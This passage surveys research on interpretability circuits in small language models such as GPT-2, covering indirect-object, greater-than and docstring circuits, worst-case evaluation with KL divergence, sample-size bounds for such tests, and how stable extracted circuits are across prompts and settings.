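The best-known circuit is for indirect object identification, the gift-giving task that He and colleagues used to compare versions of Pythia-160M. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the recipient, and not "John", the giver. As Wang, Variengien and colleagues reported in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), GPT-2 small preferred the recipient to the giver in 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts. They traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which they said carry out a simple algorithm:

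1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John and John).
2. Remove any name that appears more than once.
3. Output the remaining name.

Some heads detect the repeated name, others turn attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues averaged their scores over all the prompts, which came from 15 templates. They also reported that the circuit failed the hardest of their tests.

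The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending from 33 to 99 makes sense. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found that the last few MLP layers of GPT-2 small raise the probability of endings later than the start year.

The docstring circuit is in a transformer with four layers and no MLPs. A docstring is a description inside a Python function that lists the function's arguments. If the arguments include "context, user, tag" and the docstring has already described "context" and "user", the model should predict "tag". Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) warned in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* that their circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance.

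### A million pairs of prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which these circuits do worst. For each task, they took 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones and ran the circuit on all one million pairs. They kept the circuit's connections and gave every other connection the value it has on the corrupted prompt, which lacks the information needed for the task. In the indirect-object task, the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, so nobody is the obvious recipient. In the greater-than task, the corrupted prompt's start year always ends in 01.

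They then compared the circuit's output probabilities with the whole model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ M(t) × ln(M(t) / C(t))

Here M(t) is the model's probability for token t, C(t) is the circuit's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is large when a token has a high probability under the model but a low one under the circuit. For example, if the model gives "Mary" a probability of 100%, the divergence is 0.7 when the circuit gives "Mary" 50% and 4.6 when it gives "Mary" 1%.

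The original studies had matched each corrupted prompt closely to an ordinary one. For indirect objects, only the names changed, whereas uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the place and the object differ. They repeated the test with a million matched pairs:

| Circuit | Mixed pairs, mean | Mixed pairs, maximum | Matched pairs, mean | Matched pairs, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
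| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Docstrings | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |

Most of the average divergence on mixed pairs therefore comes from the mixing. The researchers defend the mixing by arguing that the proposed algorithm for indirect objects uses only the names, so changing the place or the object outside the circuit shouldn't matter. The prompts also still follow the same template.

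That is a fair objection to the claim that the circuit alone accounts for the model's output. But Wang and colleagues had mainly compared the scores of the two names, while the KL divergence covers every token. In the worst mixed pair, the ordinary prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". In the corrupted prompt, Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone, so "them" would be a sensible ending. When the same ordinary prompt was paired with a different corrupted prompt, the circuit's top three answers were "them", "the" and "Tiffany". The circuit still ranked Tiffany above Sean, but the KL divergence was 14.03.

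Some of the figures for mixed pairs also look wrong. In one of the ten worst pairs, the model and the circuit both ranked "Erica" first, yet the reported divergence is 13.35. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so its top choice has a probability of at least 1 in 50,000, and "Erica" can add no more than ln 50,000, or 10.8, to the divergence. The rest would have to come from words with a high probability in the model and a very low one in the circuit, but the published top answers show no such words. The published examples of matched pairs contain no such conflict, so the figures for matched pairs are probably more reliable.

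Even on matched pairs, the worst case for indirect objects is about 15 standard deviations above the mean. In some of these failures, the circuit names the wrong person as the recipient of the gift. In one prompt, Stephen and Jacob had fun at the house and Jacob gave a necklace to someone. The model answered "Stephen", but the circuit answered "Jacob" with high confidence. The greater-than circuit did much better, giving valid top answers in all ten of its worst matched pairs.

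### How many samples are enough?

Testing a million pairs can't establish the true maximum, because some untested pair may be worse. Sampling can only establish a limit that most inputs stay below, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many samples this takes.

A tester who wants a limit that covers at least 95% of all inputs can use the largest divergence among 59 independent samples. This limit is too low only if all 59 samples come from the 95% of inputs with the lowest divergence, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. But the largest of 59 values may be far higher than necessary.

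With more samples, the tester can pick a lower value and remain just as confident. The tester sorts n samples from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (p + ε)n, rounded up, where p is the share of inputs to cover and ε is a safety margin. This limit is too low only if at least (p + ε)n samples fall below the true cutoff, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. For p = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the table in the paper lists 1,282 samples for 95% confidence. The tester would take the 1,231st smallest value, leaving 51 samples above it. A simpler formula bounds the chance of error at exp(−2nε²), but it requires 14,979 samples for the same confidence. Covering 99.9% of inputs with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 takes 31,236 samples.

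The million mixed pairs are not independent, since each prompt appears in 1,000 of them. The researchers therefore suggest treating them as 1,000 samples, which lowers the confidence to 92% for p = 0.95 and ε = 0.01. The figures for matched pairs are much more reliable because the researchers drew those pairs independently. About 95% of matched pairs for indirect objects have a divergence of 1.65 or less.

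These limits apply only to the kind of prompt sampled. The indirect-object prompts had just eight possible objects, and their template always named the recipient before the giver.

### The edge of the greater-than task

The ten worst mixed pairs for greater-than all have a late start year, 1694 or 1788, and a corrupted year ending in 01. After 94 only five endings are allowed (95 to 99), while after 01 there are 98 (02 to 99). Suppose the model spreads its guesses evenly over the five and the circuit spreads its guesses evenly over the 98. The divergence is then

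D = 5 × (1/5) × ln((1/5) / (1/98)) = ln(98/5) ≈ 3.0

If the circuit made the same mistake for every start year, the divergence would still depend heavily on the year:

| Start year ends in | Allowed endings | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 05 | 94 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 49 | 0.69 |
| 94 | 5 | 2.98 |

A large divergence at the edge of the range can therefore be explained without a second mechanism. Across the whole sample of mixed pairs, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did find that the circuit diverged least for early years and most for late ones.

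But this can't be the full explanation. The matched pairs also have a corrupted year ending in 01, and their largest divergence was only 0.60. The worst mixed pair would have been a matched pair if its corrupted prompt had contained "dispute" instead of "voyage". In that pair, both the circuit and the model ranked 95 first, so the circuit's output wasn't uniform. Either the noun matters far more than the account of the circuit suggests, or the mixed figures are unreliable here too.

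### Kisses and necklaces

For indirect objects, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect a second mechanism. Many of the worst prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when the object is romantic.

The ten worst mixed pairs are weak evidence for this. Six have a kiss or a necklace, but the other four have a basketball. In all ten, a man gives something to a woman while the corrupted prompt contains only men's names, so gender could explain the result just as well. The matched pairs are more convincing. Eight of the ten worst have a kiss, a necklace or a ring, which are three of the eight possible objects, and the names no longer follow that pattern. When the researchers grouped the mixed pairs by object, those with a kiss or a necklace again did especially badly, although some other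 combinations of object and place did too.

The researchers have not identified the components responsible. A simple next step would be to change only the object, for example from "drink" to "kiss", and see whether the divergence rises. Patching the components outside the circuit one at a time could then show which matter only for romantic objects.

The docstring results show how the corrupted prompt can cause a failure. Seven of the ten worst mixed pairs share one corrupted prompt, which has an argument called "file". The circuit answered "file" in all seven, although the ordinary prompts don't contain that word. Components outside the circuit must have carried the word to the output, so the circuit leaves out a path that can affect the answer. But this kind of ablation also adds misleading information to the network, and replacing the same values with an average might have done less damage.

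### When both names appear twice

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose prompts that the algorithm for indirect objects can't solve. They inserted "Mary was happy" before John gives her the drink, so that both names appear twice. Step 2 of the algorithm then removes both and leaves nothing to output. In another version, Mary's name appears three times. They tested 200 prompts of each kind and measured the recipient's score minus the giver's:

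| Mentions of the recipient | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

A difference of 2.12 means odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of the recipient. The model does worse on these prompts but still favours the right name, so it can't be following the three steps exactly. The circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain. A ratio of 2.59 means that the circuit is not behaving like the model, although it would look like a success if judged on accuracy alone.

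Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the ablation. The original circuit has connections that carry information about the second "John" to the heads, but none that do so for a second "Mary". Ordinary prompts don't need any, because they repeat only John's name. When the researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, the heads can detect only John's repetition, so they turn attention away from John and the circuit answers "Mary". In the whole model, several of these heads divide their attention about equally between the two repeated names.

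The researchers then used Wang and colleagues' method to search for new circuits. These contained all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original, plus 10 extra connections when the recipient's name appeared twice and 20 when it appeared three times. The model seems to handle the unusual prompts with mostly the same mechanism, so the result counts against the three-step description rather than suggesting that the model switches mechanisms.

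How the model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. With both names repeated, its average margin was 2.83 when the recipient came first in the prompt and 1.20 when the giver did. One early head attended about twice as much to whichever name came first.

### Families of prompts

Name order also matters on ordinary prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of one for the whole task. They started with 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and kept those the model answered correctly.

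Their method starts with the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head among them, it finds the signals from earlier components that made the head attend to a particular token. It removes the strongest signals one by one until the attention falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the heads that sent those signals. Each trace takes only one ordinary run of the model and needs no corrupted prompt.

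Franco and colleagues grouped the traces by how much they overlapped. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each name order. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that matched the wording of the prompts. In Gemma-2 2B, they did not divide cleanly by either name order or wording.

Both of GPT-2's groups use the same name mover head, but the head receives different signals. In one prompt, Jack and Kelly go to the garden and Jack gives away a basketball. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover head responds to that mark. This can't work when the recipient comes first, so the head then uses more general cues about sentence structure. A comparison that only listed the heads in each circuit could easily miss this difference. In the Darmstadt team's study of word frequency, by contrast, circuits with different connections did nearly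 the same job.

The evidence for two mechanisms is still incomplete. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call those descriptions suggestive. The method also doesn't trace what happens before a signal leaves an MLP layer. A stronger test would be to patch the "second item" mark onto the first name and see whether the model then chooses that name.

If the two groups reflect different mechanisms, the million indirect-object pairs covered only one of them, because the recipient always came first.

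### How much the circuit depends on the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much a circuit depends on which prompts happen to be in the dataset. They made 100 versions of each dataset by drawing prompts from it at random, with repeats allowed, and extracted a circuit from each version. Across three models and three tasks, including indirect objects and greater-than, the circuits had an average overlap of only 0.56. The average was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones. They paraphrased prompts for only two of the three tasks, so the 0.80 is not directly comparable with the other averages.

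Some of this variation comes from the model rather than the method. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of replacing each connection's value in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Which circuit is found also depends on the extraction program's settings. For the greater-than task in the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, two settings produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections. These circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, respectively, but their reported overlap of 0.086 means that they shared only three connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across 100 resampled datasets is above 0.8.

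*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tries to separate the causes of variance in the circuits found. When connections were scored more accurately, circuits were at least as stable under resampling, and often more stable, but they still differed between templates. Training models with very few nonzero weights didn't clearly eliminate these differences either.

The same paper's measure of failure on a single prompt can mislead a search for worst cases. It is the distance of the faithfulness ratio from 1, which can be enormous when going from the corrupted prompt to the ordinary one barely changes the whole model's margin. If the model's margin changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the ratio is 21 and the measure is 20, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. On one verb-agreement prompt, the measure was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections and about 80 for a larger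 one. Ranking prompts by this measure would mostly find those where the model's margin barely changes. The KL divergence avoids this particular problem because it doesn't divide by the change in the model's margin.

Averages can also hide separate mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* extracted one circuit from a dataset that was half addition and half questions about which object is in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Circuits extracted from each task separately scored 0.12 or less on the other task. The mixed circuit did well on both tasks because it contained parts of both separate circuits, but its high scores did not show this.

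In the same paper's comparison of task variants, circuits worked in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for seven. Among the 21 pairs of indirect-object variants, they worked in both directions for only three and in neither for four. The indirect-object task, which once seemed to have a single circuit, therefore now has some of the best evidence for several.

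To find such groups without choosing them in advance, the researchers clustered prompts by which connections mattered for each one. The clustering separated the variants in all seven of the clearest cases. For the other pairs, circuits from the clusters were not consistently easier to tell apart than circuits from random groups of prompts.

### Chosen, random and worst-case prompts

Nainani and colleagues needed only a few hundred prompts to show that the three-step algorithm was incomplete, because they knew what it predicted. The million pairs could not have exposed this problem, since their template never repeats the recipient's name. But the three steps give a tester no reason to try prompts that mention a necklace.

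Random sampling is the easiest way to find out how common a failure is. With 1,282 independent prompts, a tester can put a fairly tight limit on the divergence for 95% of inputs, but up to one input in 20 may exceed that limit. Random samples from a template also provide no information about sentences the template never produces.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed the romantic objects by searching for the worst cases. The search took a million runs of the circuit per task, which is feasible for GPT-2 small but would take a lot of compute for a large model. It ranked only a random sample, so it could still miss very rare failures. A program that repeatedly changed a prompt to increase the divergence might find some of those, though it wouldn't show how often they occur. The extreme cases also take work to interpret, because the corrupted prompt, the measure or a narrow range of valid answers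 can produce them. Controlled prompts that change one word at a time are the natural way to test each explanation.

For greater-than, a tester could run every prompt the template allows instead of a sample. Each combination of noun and century has fewer than 100 possible start years, and each prompt has only one matched corrupted version, so a million runs would cover every start year for 10,000 combinations. Indirect-object prompts have too many combinations of names, places, objects and wordings to test them all, and proofs that cover every input have so far worked only for much smaller networks.
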